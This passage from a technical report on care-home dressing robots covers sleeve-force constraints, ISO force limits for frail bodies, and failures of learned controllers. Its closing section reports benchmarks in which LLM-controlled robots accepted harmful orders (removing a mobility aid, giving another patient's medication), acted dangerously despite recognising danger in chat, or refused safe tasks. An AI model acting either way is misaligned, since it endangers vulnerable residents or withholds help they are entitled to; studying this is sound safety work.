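The constraints then look like this, with illustrative numbers throughout:

| Subject | Constraint | Test |
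|---|---|---|
| Force | The pull on the sleeve stays below 35 newtons, whatever the learned controller commands. | Dress a dummy arm with the elbow bent at several angles, and deliberately send the robot bad commands. Measure at the elbow as well as the gripper. |
| Speed | The gripper pulls at no more than 5 centimetres a second but can give way at 20 or more. | Command higher speeds and film the result. Then draw the dummy arm away and check that the gripper follows. |
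| Detection time | The robot starts to give way early enough to stay under the force limit, and at most 0.2 seconds after the pull passes 15 newtons. | A motor jerks the dummy arm back at 20 centimetres a second while a separate sensor records the time. Repeat with thin and thick cardigans. |
| Release | The pull falls below 5 newtons within a second, and a care worker can free the garment with one hand even if the power is off. | Repeat the jerk test with the software frozen, then with the power cut. Ask care workers to free the sleeve without coaching. |
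| Care worker's position | The robot pulls only while a care worker is within arm's reach of the resident and can stop it with both hands full. | The care worker walks away at each stage, and the robot must stop pulling and slacken the sleeve. Then try the stop while the care worker is supporting the resident. |

The "both hands full" condition reflects how people would probably use such a robot. Chance, Winstone and colleagues describe a typical scenario in which a carer physically supports a frail person while the robot helps with the clothing. That carer would struggle to press a red button on the wall. A spoken command or a foot switch might work, and the test would show which does.

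Releasing the sleeve can also cause harm, as the STPA table showed, because a resident leaning against it may lurch. It is therefore better for the robot to give way gradually than to drop the garment, at least while the resident is seated. The hazard needs a separate analysis when the resident is standing.

When the force passes 35 newtons, the dressing robot built by Rafiq and colleagues pauses and asks the user, through a typed chatbot, to choose between helping, letting the robot try, and abandoning the task. The robot's arm can be moved by hand only after the user chooses to help. This is reasonable for a healthy volunteer, but a frightened resident with one arm caught in a cardigan should not have to type an answer first. In a care home, the robot should slacken the sleeve before asking.

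None of these constraints prescribes a particular device, so designers can still use the preferred kind of remedy. A gripper that mechanically slips at a set force could meet the force limit without sensors or software, and a cardigan with wide armholes would make snags rarer. The force monitor would then be a backup, and the instruction to "check that the elbow is straight" would be a last resort.

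### Dignity, privacy and refusal

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as involving something of value to the people concerned, so loss of dignity can be on the list of losses from the first step. Similarly, BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, calls a potential source of psychological, societal or environmental harm an "ethical hazard". The *RAIN Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems White Paper* explains this term and recommends including such hazards in the ordinary hazard assessment.

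*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the guide-word technique to ethical hazards and tries it on an assistive robot. Analysts apply the guide words to the robot's functions to see which of the standard's ethical hazards could arise, according to the website Stories and Computing.

The mammography study shows how easily an assessment can understate these harms. Its scale has only one level for non-physical harm, "annoyance", although Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that such harm can reach deep distress and that small upsets can add up over a session. Their design handles these harms better than their scale does. MammoBot applies safer design to privacy by tracking posture with thermal cameras instead of ordinary ones, so it never collects recognisable pictures of a patient. The radiographer also has to check on the patient before each exposure and each major movement,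 and obtain the patient's assent where possible.

For a dressing robot in a care home, the rules could be:

- If the resident says no, cries out or pulls the arm away, the robot slackens the sleeve. It resumes only after the care worker has asked again and confirmed that the resident agrees. To test this, actors perform refusals that care staff have described, including silent ones, and the engineers count how many the robot misses.
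- After two refusals, the robot stays off until a care worker starts a new session. The log shows whether it did.
- The robot does not start until the door is shut, and it calls for help if the resident has been half-dressed for more than two minutes. A door sensor and a timer can check both.
- The robot stores no colour images and deletes its depth recordings when the session ends. An engineer inspects the disk and the network traffic afterwards.

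The first rule treats every unclear movement as a refusal, so the robot will sometimes stop when a person is only scratching an itch. This delays dressing by about a minute, whereas missing a real refusal means dressing someone against their will. The rule is a bigger problem for residents with a strong tremor, whom the robot might never manage to dress. They should be outside the robot's operating conditions unless the team finds a reliable way to tell tremor from refusal.

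Rules like these cover only what a sensor or a log can record. A resident may find it humiliating to be dressed by a machine even when the door is shut and the robot follows every timing rule. Staff can find this out only by asking residents, or by watching the faces of those who cannot answer.

### Can the list of hazards ever be complete?

A care home is an open environment, and nobody can list everything that might happen in one. Dogramadzi and colleagues, who developed ESHA, expect the number of possible interactions to grow so fast with each new task and setting that finding them all by hand becomes impractical. They also warn that a set of guide words can mislead a manufacturer into thinking the assessment is complete. Harper and Caleb-Solly add that a missing hazard undermines any calculated probability of harm, because the calculation depends on a complete list of hazards.

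A good constraint covers causes that nobody thought of. The limit on how hard the sleeve can pull works whether the sleeve caught on an elbow, a wristwatch or a plaster cast. This is a practical reason to follow STPA in describing hazards as states of the whole system, whatever their cause.

It does not help with a hazard that nobody has identified. If a resident has an oxygen tube under their cardigan, for example, the robot could pull it loose with a few newtons, well within the force limit, and still pass every test in the table above.

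Narrowing the operating conditions can deal with many such cases. Here, the care home could exclude residents with tubes or drips. Harper and Caleb-Solly note that engineers usually handle unplanned interactions this way, by supervising the system or restricting its surroundings. But each restriction reduces the robot's benefit, and the residents excluded are often those who need the most help with dressing.

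Harper and Caleb-Solly also propose a more modest standard of proof. Under UK law, a developer must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means showing that a competent engineer would not have found more hazards or better remedies. They are working on a stricter classification so that analysts at least know where their list of hazards is incomplete. They concede that a risk reduced as far as practicable may still be too high to accept. This matters a great deal in a care home, where staff can always dress the resident by hand.

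The list of hazards also has to change once the robot is in use. Leveson and Thomas expect later steps of an analysis to uncover new hazards, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that the method also works on systems already in service. A care home could adopt the rule that when an event matches no entry on the list, even if it hurt nobody, staff stop using the robot in that situation until the analysts have added the hazard, written a constraint and tested it. The rule depends on care workers reporting near misses, such as a tube that nearly came loose, so they must be able to report in seconds and without being blamed.

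## How much force may a robot apply to a frail person?

The 35-newton limit on the snagged sleeve was only a placeholder. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) Industrial cobots have official limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that gives a maximum force and pressure for each part of a worker's body. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, incorporated this material in its 2025 revision (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the limits did not change.

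ISO excludes non-industrial robots from the specification but says the principles may be useful elsewhere. Researchers still use its force limits for care robots.

### Impact, clamping, force and pressure

A contact is transient if the robot bumps into a body part that can move away, and quasi-static if it presses the body part against a fixed object, such as an armrest. People tolerate more force if it lasts only a moment, so for most of the body the limit is twice as high during the first half second as it is afterwards.

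Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so 50 newtons is a firm push from a padded gripper but could cut a lip if applied through the edge of a spoon. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires a robot to stay within limits on both force and pressure. The pressure limit protects people from edges and corners. The force limit is also needed because a padded or broad surface can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over even when it presses gently on any one spot.

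| Body part | Sustained force | Sustained peak pressure | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No extra allowance |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | Twice as much |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 190–220 N/cm² | Twice as much |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Twice as much |

A resident with a walking frame would presumably fall at a much lower force than a healthy worker. A push of 140 newtons might therefore leave the chest uninjured but cause a fall that breaks a hip. DGUV also tells designers to keep the robot away from the head, which a feeding robot cannot do.

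Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show that ISO/TS 15066 contradicts itself about contact that is brief but traps the body part. It can be read as applying the lower limit, because the person cannot recoil, or twice that limit, because the force does not last. Residents spend much of the day against a mattress, a chair back or an armrest, so such contacts will be common, and the lower limit is the sensible choice.

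### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification also converts force limits into speed limits for impacts. Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from a model in which two masses collide with a spring between them. The spring stands for the person's flesh. It is most compressed at the moment when the robot and the body part move at the same speed. By then the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², and the model assumes that the spring has stored all of it, which is F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives:

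permitted speed v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

- v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, so a resident's own movement counts.
- F is the force limit for that body part.
- k is the stiffness of the tissue, meaning the force needed to compress it by a given distance.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part: 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body). For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying.

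*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the upper arm a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre (30,000 newtons per metre) and an effective mass of 3 kilograms. If the robot's moving parts weigh 19 kilograms and it holds a half-kilogram cardigan, its effective mass is 10 kilograms, and the reduced mass of the robot and arm is 2.31 kilograms. The permitted speed is then 150 ÷ √(2.31 × 30,000), or 0.57 metres a second.

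For a frailer resident, a designer might halve the force limit to 75 newtons, which halves the permitted speed to 0.29 metres a second. Halving is only an illustration, since there is no agreed factor for frailty. The table also shows the doubled limit for brief impacts and the case of a resident's arm that rests against an armrest and cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite in that case, so the reduced mass equals the robot's full 10 kilograms.

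| Situation | Permitted speed | With the force limit halved |
|---|---|---|
| Arm free to move, brief-impact limit (300 N) | 1.14 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Arm free to move, sustained limit (150 N) | 0.57 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Arm against an armrest, sustained limit (150 N) | 0.27 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

For the same robot and upper arm, the permitted speed varies by a factor of eight depending on the designer's assumptions. The strictest limit, 0.14 metres a second, also conflicts with the constraints for the snagged sleeve, which require the gripper to follow a retreating arm at 0.2 metres a second. If the arm stops against the armrest, the gripper could hit it faster than the limit allows.

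The formula has a more serious flaw for frail people. Its body masses derive from data on men of average build, and the specification's bibliography lists a 1988 report on male military aviators. A thin resident's arm might have an effective mass of 1.5 kilograms instead of 3. Entering this value raises the permitted speed from 0.57 to 0.76 metres a second, because a lighter arm recoils more easily. However, a resident's arm may recoil into a stiff shoulder, which the model leaves out.

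### The pain study behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. Researchers fixed each person rigidly in a test rig, using aids such as vacuum mattresses. A machine pressed a rounded plunger, 14 millimetres square, against one of 29 points on the body and raised the force by 2 to 5 newtons a second. The person pushed a button when the pressure became painful.

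DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds, while age made little difference within this range. The plunger caused only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for healthy people, but warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

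Nobody over 66 took part. The method would also exclude many residents with dementia, because participants must notice when pain begins and press a button.

Even healthy people can feel pain from contact within the limits. For each point on the body, DGUV's guidance sets the pressure limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them were at or below the limit. The force limits come from a separate review of 180 publications and concern injury, not pain. Half of the Mainz participants felt pain at 15 newtons or less when the small plunger pressed on the chewing muscle, although the force limit for the face is 65 newtons.

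Newer work fills some of the gaps. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested actual impacts, but only on 90 Korean men. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports further impact tests that will be used in the next revision of the standard. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* shows that researchers can test older adults, although it covers only those who were free of pain. Better data on these groups would still not show what happens to fragile skin and bone.

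### How an older body differs

The injury a dressing robot is most likely to cause is probably a skin tear, a shallow wound caused by mechanical force such as handling or pulling off a plaster. Most skin tears occur on the arms and legs (El Genedy-Kalyoncu, Völzer and Kottner, 2025, *Development of a multivariable prognostic prediction model for skin tears*). LeBlanc and colleagues examined 380 residents of Canadian care homes, in a study summarised in *Development and Validation of the Content of a Mobile Digital Board-Game Application*. One in five already had a skin tear, and 18.9% developed a new one within four weeks. These tears happened during everyday life and care, without a robot.

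*Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies. People who had already had a skin tear had about nine times the odds of another, or about four times if one outlying study is left out. People with purpura, which are purple patches from bleeding under the skin, had roughly three times the odds of a tear. So did long-term users of corticosteroids, though this comes from a single study. Nurses can see or look up all three risk factors before a robot touches anyone, so they are practical criteria for the operating conditions.

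Setting a limit is harder for the many residents who take anticoagulants. These drugs slow clotting, so the same squeeze can leave a larger bruise. But Guan and colleagues do not include anticoagulants in their list of 22 risk factors for skin tears, and the Mainz study tested only healthy people. A lower limit for these residents makes sense, but neither study gives a basis for choosing the number.

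#### Bones and joints

Frail people's bones can break during routine care. *Atraumatic Fractures in Multi-Morbid Older Adults* (Rohaiem, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes five frail women who had fractures without a fall or a blow. One woman's upper arm broke during routine care in hospital, and her daughter discovered the break because the arm was swollen. A nurse heard a loud crack while turning another woman in bed. The paper cites a rate of 0.84 such fractures per 100 people a year in American nursing homes, which would be about one every 18 months in a home with 80 residents. A long robot trial may well include a fracture of this kind that the robot did not cause.

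Three of the five women had spiral fractures, which typically result from twisting. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 cover a robot pressing on the surface of the body, but not twisting or bending a limb, which a dressing robot can easily do through a tight sleeve.

A contracture, in which the tissues around a joint have shortened and it no longer moves through its full range, makes this worse. A sleeve that pulls sideways on a resident's hand with 18 newtons, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, applies a turning force of about 11 newton metres to the shoulder. The same pull 10 centimetres from the shoulder applies less than 2. A dressing robot therefore needs limits on the angle and turning force at each joint as well as on the pull. *Characteristics of Elderly Long-Term Care Residents Who Were Injured*, a Korean study of residents taken to emergency departments, treats overextended movements as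 a cause of injury separate from falls and from hitting something.

#### Why pain is a poor warning

Park and colleagues state that pain-based limits rest on the assumption that pain starts before even a mild injury. This is reasonable for a healthy worker. In a frail resident, injury can come first, because fragile skin and bone give way at a lower force and nerve damage, for example from diabetes, delays or removes the pain. One of the women Rohaiem and colleagues describe, who had diabetes and nerve-related joint damage, broke her thigh bone. She heard a loud crack and could not walk, but she felt no pain.

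Other residents feel pain but cannot report it. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management*, a trial plan for care residents with dementia, relies on staff to recognise pain by watching residents. The woman with the broken upper arm also had dementia, and she grimaced when doctors examined the arm.

A pain-based force limit and a spoken "stop" both depend on the resident feeling pain in time, so both can fail when a resident does not. The spoken "stop" also depends on the resident being able to speak. For these residents, the force limit has to be based on what injures tissue, and staff have to check the skin and limbs afterwards.

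### Why 18, 65 and 120 newtons are not comparable

Published care robots use very different force thresholds. Hao and colleagues stopped their dressing trials at 18 newtons, while Sun and colleagues set their cut-off at 120 newtons. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a spoon holder that snaps at 65 newtons. These three numbers measure different things, so they don't show which robot is gentlest.

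| | 18 N | 65 N | 120 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Dressing | Feeding | Dressing |
| What it measures | Force at the robot's gripper, estimated from the torque in its joints | Peak force in a sudden impact | Force at the robot's tool |
| What happens there | The trial stops | A plastic part breaks and the spoon comes off | A safety limit trips |
| Where it comes from | An earlier dressing study | The ISO/TS 15066 limit for the face | Sun and colleagues give no derivation |

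Neither dressing threshold was measured at the skin. A hard seam that concentrated 18 newtons on a tenth of a square centimetre of elbow would exert a pressure of 180 newtons per square centimetre, just below the limit for a healthy worker. But the pressure would be only 6 newtons per square centimetre if a soft sleeve spread 120 newtons over 20 square centimetres. The direction of the force also matters, because a pull along a straight arm loads the shoulder differently from a sideways pull on the hand.

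Sun and colleagues' robot may stay far below its 120-newton threshold in nearly every dressing, but that is a high ceiling for a frail arm. They also capped the robot's momentum at 20 kilogram-metres per second. On the rough model used above, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms reaches this cap at 2 metres a second, more than three times the permitted speed for a free upper arm at the sustained limit. These settings may be acceptable for healthy volunteers under supervision, but a care home should not adopt them without measurements at the skin.

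#### How the breakaway spoon works

The spoon holder by Chang and colleagues protects the user without sensors or software. It is a 3D-printed plastic shaft between the robot's gripper and an ordinary spoon. The shaft is U-shaped and has a thin slot across it, so that stress concentrates at the slot and the shaft breaks there. The team printed the plastic layers parallel to the intended break because other orientations left a ragged edge.

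The holder must also withstand normal use. The team measured the force needed to scoop uncooked black beans and multiplied it by 2.5 to allow for other foods, which gave a minimum strength of 25 newtons.

Researchers measured the breaking force by dropping weighted holders onto a force sensor from increasing heights, with three trials at each height near the breaking point. Four designs broke at about 45, 53, 65 and 76 newtons. A deeper slot made the holder weaker, and thicker printed walls made it stronger.

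The chosen design's reported breaking force of 65.0 newtons rests on a single reading. Three holders were tested at each drop height. At 4.2 centimetres, all three survived, with peaks of about 63 newtons. At 4.4 centimetres, two broke and the third survived a peak of 65.0 newtons. All three broke at 4.6 centimetres. The true breaking force is therefore probably close to 65 newtons but slightly above it, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. In a check of the test rig, the measured force also differed from the calculated force by 17.7%.

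The tests did not include impacts at an angle, a holder mounted on a robot, or a slow push. A slow push matters when a resident's head is against a headrest, because the spoon could then press steadily at 60 newtons without breaking the holder.

The 65-newton target is also doubtful for a spoon. A spoon edge 1 millimetre thick, pressed against 2 centimetres of lip with 65 newtons of force, exerts a pressure of 325 newtons per square centimetre, about three times the limit for the face. None of the 29 points in the Mainz study was inside the mouth. For a frail resident, a better starting point would be the 45-newton version with a blunt silicone spoon, which spreads the force.

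### Lifting needs different limits

A resident who weighs 60 kilograms presses down with about 590 newtons. The table's sustained force limit for the back is 210 newtons, so a robot that followed it could not lift residents. The pressure limits, by contrast, are too high. If a sling supports the resident over 2,000 square centimetres, the average pressure is 0.3 newtons per square centimetre, several hundred times below the limit. But a resident who sits for hours on a badly placed strap can develop a pressure ulcer at pressures far below the table's limits.

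For lifting, designers need to know how the load is distributed, how long it lasts and how much shear, or sideways drag, it puts on the skin. If a sling slips while carrying a resident, it can pull the skin along while the bone underneath stays in place. A sensor that records only the vertical load would still read 590 newtons and would not detect the shear.

ISO's draft report on contact between machines and people, *Safety of machinery*, puts sliding contact with shear in a separate group and also sorts contacts by how often they happen. It allows only 22 newtons in one group of sustained contacts. The draft is not specific to care, but both distinctions suit a robot that handles the same person every day.

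Care staff already have rules for spreading a load. The dementia trial plan advises them to turn a resident in bed by holding the shoulders and hips and rolling the body as one piece, or by using a draw sheet, rather than pulling on the arms. A robot that turns residents should follow the same rules, and its designers could test this with a pressure-sensing mat and a jointed dummy. A good turn would put little pressure on the heels and hips, cause little sliding and not pull on the arms, even if the total force is high.

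### What data would be needed

Researchers cannot press on residents until their skin tears. They can, however, measure good human care. Skilled care workers could dress, turn and feed residents while wearing thin force-sensing gloves, with pressure and shear sensors in the garments or the sling. Taping sensors to the skin would be a mistake, because the use of adhesives and dressings is itself a risk factor for skin tears. The recordings should include:

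- force, contact area, shear and duration at the skin
- the angle and turning force at the shoulder, elbow and wrist
- each resident's earlier skin tears, bruising, contractures, bone density, nerve damage and medication
- a skin check before the session, straight afterwards and a day or two later
- signs of pain, as judged by someone who knows the resident

These recordings would show which forces residents usually tolerate, but not the point at which injury begins. Tests on donated tissue and artificial skin could help locate that point, particularly for shear and twisting. Researchers need to combine the two kinds of data because a force that care workers use every day may cause some of today's skin tears.

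Any resulting limit would then have to be tested in a trial large enough to detect harm against an already high rate of injury. If 19% of residents develop a new skin tear within four weeks without the robot, a trial would need about 280 residents with the robot and 280 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 29%. The two dressing studies had 12 and 9 participants in their final tests with people.

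Until such data exist, designers can treat the ISO limits as a ceiling the robot must never reach and base the working limit on measurements of the forces skilled care workers apply. The working limit should be adjustable for each resident. People with a recent skin tear, a severe contracture or an earlier fracture during care should not take part in the first trials.

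## How do learned controllers fail when they touch people?

A force limit protects a resident after the controller has made a mistake. How often the controller makes one depends largely on its training, and neither of the two dressing controllers learned from anyone like a care-home resident. Both usually work well with volunteers but do worse when a movement or a sleeve differs from the training data. Robots that take spoken requests can also fail because the general-purpose model that runs them may identify a danger and still carry out the request.

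### How engineers train a dressing controller

Hao and colleagues first trained a controller in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software earned points as the sleeve covered more of a simulated arm, lost points for pulling hard or coming too close to the body, and gradually shifted towards movements that scored well. The arms were set in many poses but stayed still during each dressing. From more than 8,000 simulated dressings, the team kept the 2,514 best and trained a new version of the controller to copy them.

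This controller then dressed eight volunteers 192 times while they moved their arms. A simulator knows exactly how far the sleeve has got, but a camera does not, so the team needed another way to score these trials. It gave pairs of pictures to a vision-language model, which is a general-purpose model that handles both images and text, and asked which picture was closer to a jacket fully on the arm. It combined 4,000 of these judgements with 4,000 that simply assumed the later picture was better, which is wrong whenever the sleeve is stuck. The final score also included force:

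score = progress − 0.1 × (force ÷ 8 newtons)², with the force term capped at 0.1

The force penalty is 0.025 points for a pull of 4 newtons and 0.1 points for a pull of 8 newtons, where it stops growing. A pull of 17 newtons therefore gets the same penalty as a pull of 8. Between 8 newtons and the cut-off at 18, the force penalty gives the controller no incentive to pull more gently, even though this is the range where a frail arm most needs it to.

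Sun and colleagues trained a controller by imitation learning to reproduce dressings that a person had steered. The controller is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short series of movements that fits the camera image. The people being dressed held still in all 210 demonstrations, so the separate geometric layer has to handle any movement by the person. That layer caps each correction to avoid jerks, so it cannot fully follow a large, fast movement.

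### Why cloth and people are hard to simulate

Hao and colleagues used still arms because their simulator becomes unstable when cloth touches a moving arm. They also found that current simulators do not model the force of cloth on a limb accurately enough, so the controller had no force readings until it was tested on real volunteers.

Cloth is hard to simulate. A simulator typically treats a garment as a mesh of points joined by spring-like links and calculates where each point will move next. In stiff cloth, a tiny movement changes the force sharply, so a simple calculation overshoots and the simulated cloth starts to shake. More stable methods are slow. *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) adds a correction that makes the calculation stable and fast enough to run while the robot puts a coat on someone. The robot plans its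 movements from this simulation instead of learning them from examples. However, it needs the user's body size and the coat's mass, stiffness and friction, and a care home is unlikely to have those measurements for every garment.

Caregiving simulators also use simplified body geometry, as *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Close-Fitting Wearable Insertion* (2026) notes. In one simulator that both dressing teams used for tests, the limbs are cylinders, with no loose skin, swollen wrists or contracted elbows.

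Simulated people also have to react to the robot. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) train a robot to help people stand up, or to lift and carry them. They argue that earlier simulations treat the person as nearly passive, although someone being helped up leans, pushes and shifts their feet. They therefore used recordings of six participants to train a simulated person to move realistically, and let the robot practise on it.

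This is an improvement, but the simulated person is cooperative. It earned points for taking part in the task, for example by keeping its feet on the ground and staying in contact with the robot's arms. The team represented weaker people by lowering joint strength, and trained the robot only on successful attempts. A robot trained this way has not been trained on residents who panic halfway up or whose knees give way.

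### What happened when people moved their arms

Hao and colleagues ran 264 trials with 12 young participants, using the new controller in 168 and two earlier ones for comparison in the other 96. On average, the sleeve covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. The upper-arm figure is more informative, because a sleeve that stops at the elbow still covers about half the arm.

Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 89% "over all 252 trials" (28 for each of nine people), but that trial count needs checking. The study compared several methods, and each was tested in only 36 of the trials. The 89% cannot be an average over all methods, because most did much worse. It most likely means 32 successes in 36 trials, with "success" meaning that the sleeve went onto the arm. On average, the garment covered 88% of the arm.

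The table shows the average share of the whole arm that the garment covered for each movement. Each figure comes from 24 trials for Hao and colleagues and about six for Sun and colleagues.

| Arm movement | Hao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the arm | 0.60 | – |
| Up and down | – | 1.00 |
| Side to side | – | 1.00 |
| Back and forth | – | 1.00 |
| Waving | 0.93 | 1.00 |
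| Using a phone | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Taking a bottle or other object | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Scratching the head | 0.86 | – |
| Rubbing the nose | 0.84 | – |
| Free movement | 0.86 | – |

With six trials, one complete failure lowers the average by 0.17, so small differences in the right-hand column mean little. The two columns also come from different robots and garments. Still, each controller performs worse on some movements than on others, and those movements differ between the two.

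Hao and colleagues got their worst result when people lowered their arm. The sleeve covered only 40% of the upper arm, and in one example it caught beneath the elbow. This is the most worrying result for a care home, because a tired resident's arm will sink in much the same way. The researchers suggest that the controller failed because the garment hid nearly the whole arm from the camera and because some people pulled hard on the narrow sleeve and the gripper as they lowered their arm. The training garments had wide or stretchy sleeves, so the training data probably included few forces that high. This is distribution shift in both the camera images and the forces, and it occurred with healthy adults under 40.

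In another failure, a participant scratched their head and the controller turned the gripper inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm. The gripper moved in front of the person's body and stopped making progress. The team knew about this error and had removed every simulated dressing that contained it from the data the controller was trained to imitate. The error still occurred when a stretched sleeve hid a real person's elbow.

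Sun and colleagues also tested how much movement their system tolerates. It began to struggle when the arm swung 80 to 100 centimetres about once a second. Few residents will do that on purpose, although a frightened one might. A more ordinary problem is movement before the hand is in the sleeve, which the team warns can spoil the alignment. Participants held still during that stage.

#### What these trials leave out

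Hao and colleagues tested no one over 39, and Sun and colleagues do not give their participants' ages. Each robot put one sleeve on one arm. Sun and colleagues' participants were seated, and Hao and colleagues' robot started with the garment already in its gripper. Liu and colleagues point out that the second sleeve is a different problem, because the first sleeve then restricts how the coat can move.

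Both studies mainly measured how far the garment got, so a controller could score 1.00 even if it left a bruise. Participants rated comfort, but neither team reports checking their skin afterwards. Sun and colleagues ended a trial if the garment made "invalid" contact with the body, but they do not report how often this happened. Neither study comes closer than this to recording unsafe events.

Some details of the procedure probably made the task easier. When Hao and colleagues collected their training data, they asked volunteers to move more slowly than usual and told them that the team would repeat trials with operational problems. This is normal in research, but in a care home an operational problem could occur while a resident is half dressed.

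### Why the frailest people are missing from the data

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, argue that the people who most need a robot's help are the least represented in the data that robots learn from. Most large robot datasets come from places without people. Collecting more data is also slow. The robot model RT-1 needed about 130,000 demonstrations, which took 17 months to record, and those did not require a person to sit still while a robot handled their clothing.

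The gap tends to sustain itself. Researchers exclude people with fragile skin or severe contractures because a trial could hurt them, and the last section recommended this for first trials. The controller then learns nothing about these people and remains less safe for them, which is a reason to exclude them from the next trial too.

A controller trained on some bodies may work on others. In simulation, Hao and colleagues' controller covered 71% of the upper arm on the arm size used for fine-tuning and 61% to 63% on three other sizes. Without fine-tuning, the same camera-based controller covered 42% on medium arms and 29% on large ones. So fine-tuning can reduce the differences in performance between bodies. But the simulated bodies differed only in arm length and thickness, so we can infer little about how the controller would perform on someone whose shoulder stops moving at 60 degrees.

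Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Physical Twins* that training data must include people with conditions such as muscular dystrophy, whose posture and range of movement differ greatly from the average. Their partial solution is a mechanical shoulder with motors that resist movement beyond a programmed limit. A robot can practise on a stiff shoulder thousands of times without hurting anyone. The device could supply much of the missing data on joint limits, but it doesn't reproduce fragile skin or fear.

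### What learning adds

Despite these failures, there is a good argument for learned controllers. People differ in shape, strength and movement, and nobody can write a rule for every combination. Fixed programs have caused trouble even in simpler tasks such as feeding, where some robots made people strain their necks to reach the spoon.

The dressing studies support this argument less directly than they seem to, because neither compared its controller with a fixed program. The baselines also relied on learning, and their results varied widely. In Sun and colleagues' trials with people, average coverage ranged from 24% for the weakest baseline to 88% for the full system, so learning does not guarantee that a controller can cope with movement.

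Giving the controller information about the arm's movement did help. Hao and colleagues retrained a copy of their camera-based controller in a second simulator with moving arms and rough force readings, which raised its coverage of the simulated upper arm from 36% to 64%. Another baseline predicted the force of each possible movement and rejected the forceful ones, but it covered only 37%, probably because it could not predict where the arm would move next.

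In Sun and colleagues' system, the component that tracks movement is not learned. Adding it raised average coverage from 78% to 88%. Coverage for the windbreaker rose from 50% to 83%, while coverage for the vest and the shirt hardly changed. Each garment had only about 12 trials, so the result is promising but not firm.

Work by Ban and colleagues suggests that learning is needed mainly to interpret the scene, and that designers can keep more of the remaining decisions in ordinary code. The team wrote the controller that produced their robot's training examples by hand. It could help a simulated person to stand because the simulator gave it the exact position of the person's armpits. A real robot has only a camera picture, and the learned controller has to work out the right movement from that.

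### Robots that take spoken requests

The dressing controllers do one task, whereas a general-purpose model could let a care worker say "help her into the blue cardigan" and leave the robot to work out the steps. Some of these models plan by choosing from a list of skills such as "pick up" and "place". Others, called vision-language-action models, turn pictures and words directly into movements.

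The danger often comes from the scene rather than the request. "Help her into the blue cardigan" is a harmless request unless there is an oxygen tube under her sleeve. The robot has to detect the tube, predict what pulling on it would do, and stop.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four chatbots from December 2023 would accept a robot carrying out various harmful tasks. All four accepted taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, away from its user. This was the only harmful task that Microsoft's Copilot accepted, while the worst chatbot accepted ten. Those models are now three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that harm to disabled people can be harder for a model to recognise than theft or violence.

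#### Do newer models do better?

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful orders to 72 language models controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. One order was to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Newer and larger open-weight models did better. Extra training on medical texts did not significantly improve results, so a "medical" model is not a safer choice for a care robot.

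These orders were harmful in themselves, whereas *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless requests in dangerous scenes, such as putting a knife away when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six recent models first answered questions about such scenes in a chat and then controlled a simulated robot arm. The share of dangerous actions rose from 14% in the chat to 47% with the arm. The last column shows the opposite error, in which a model controlling the robot refused a safe task or otherwise left it unfinished.

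| Model | Dangerous actions in chat | Dangerous actions with the simulated arm | Safe tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% | 11–31% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
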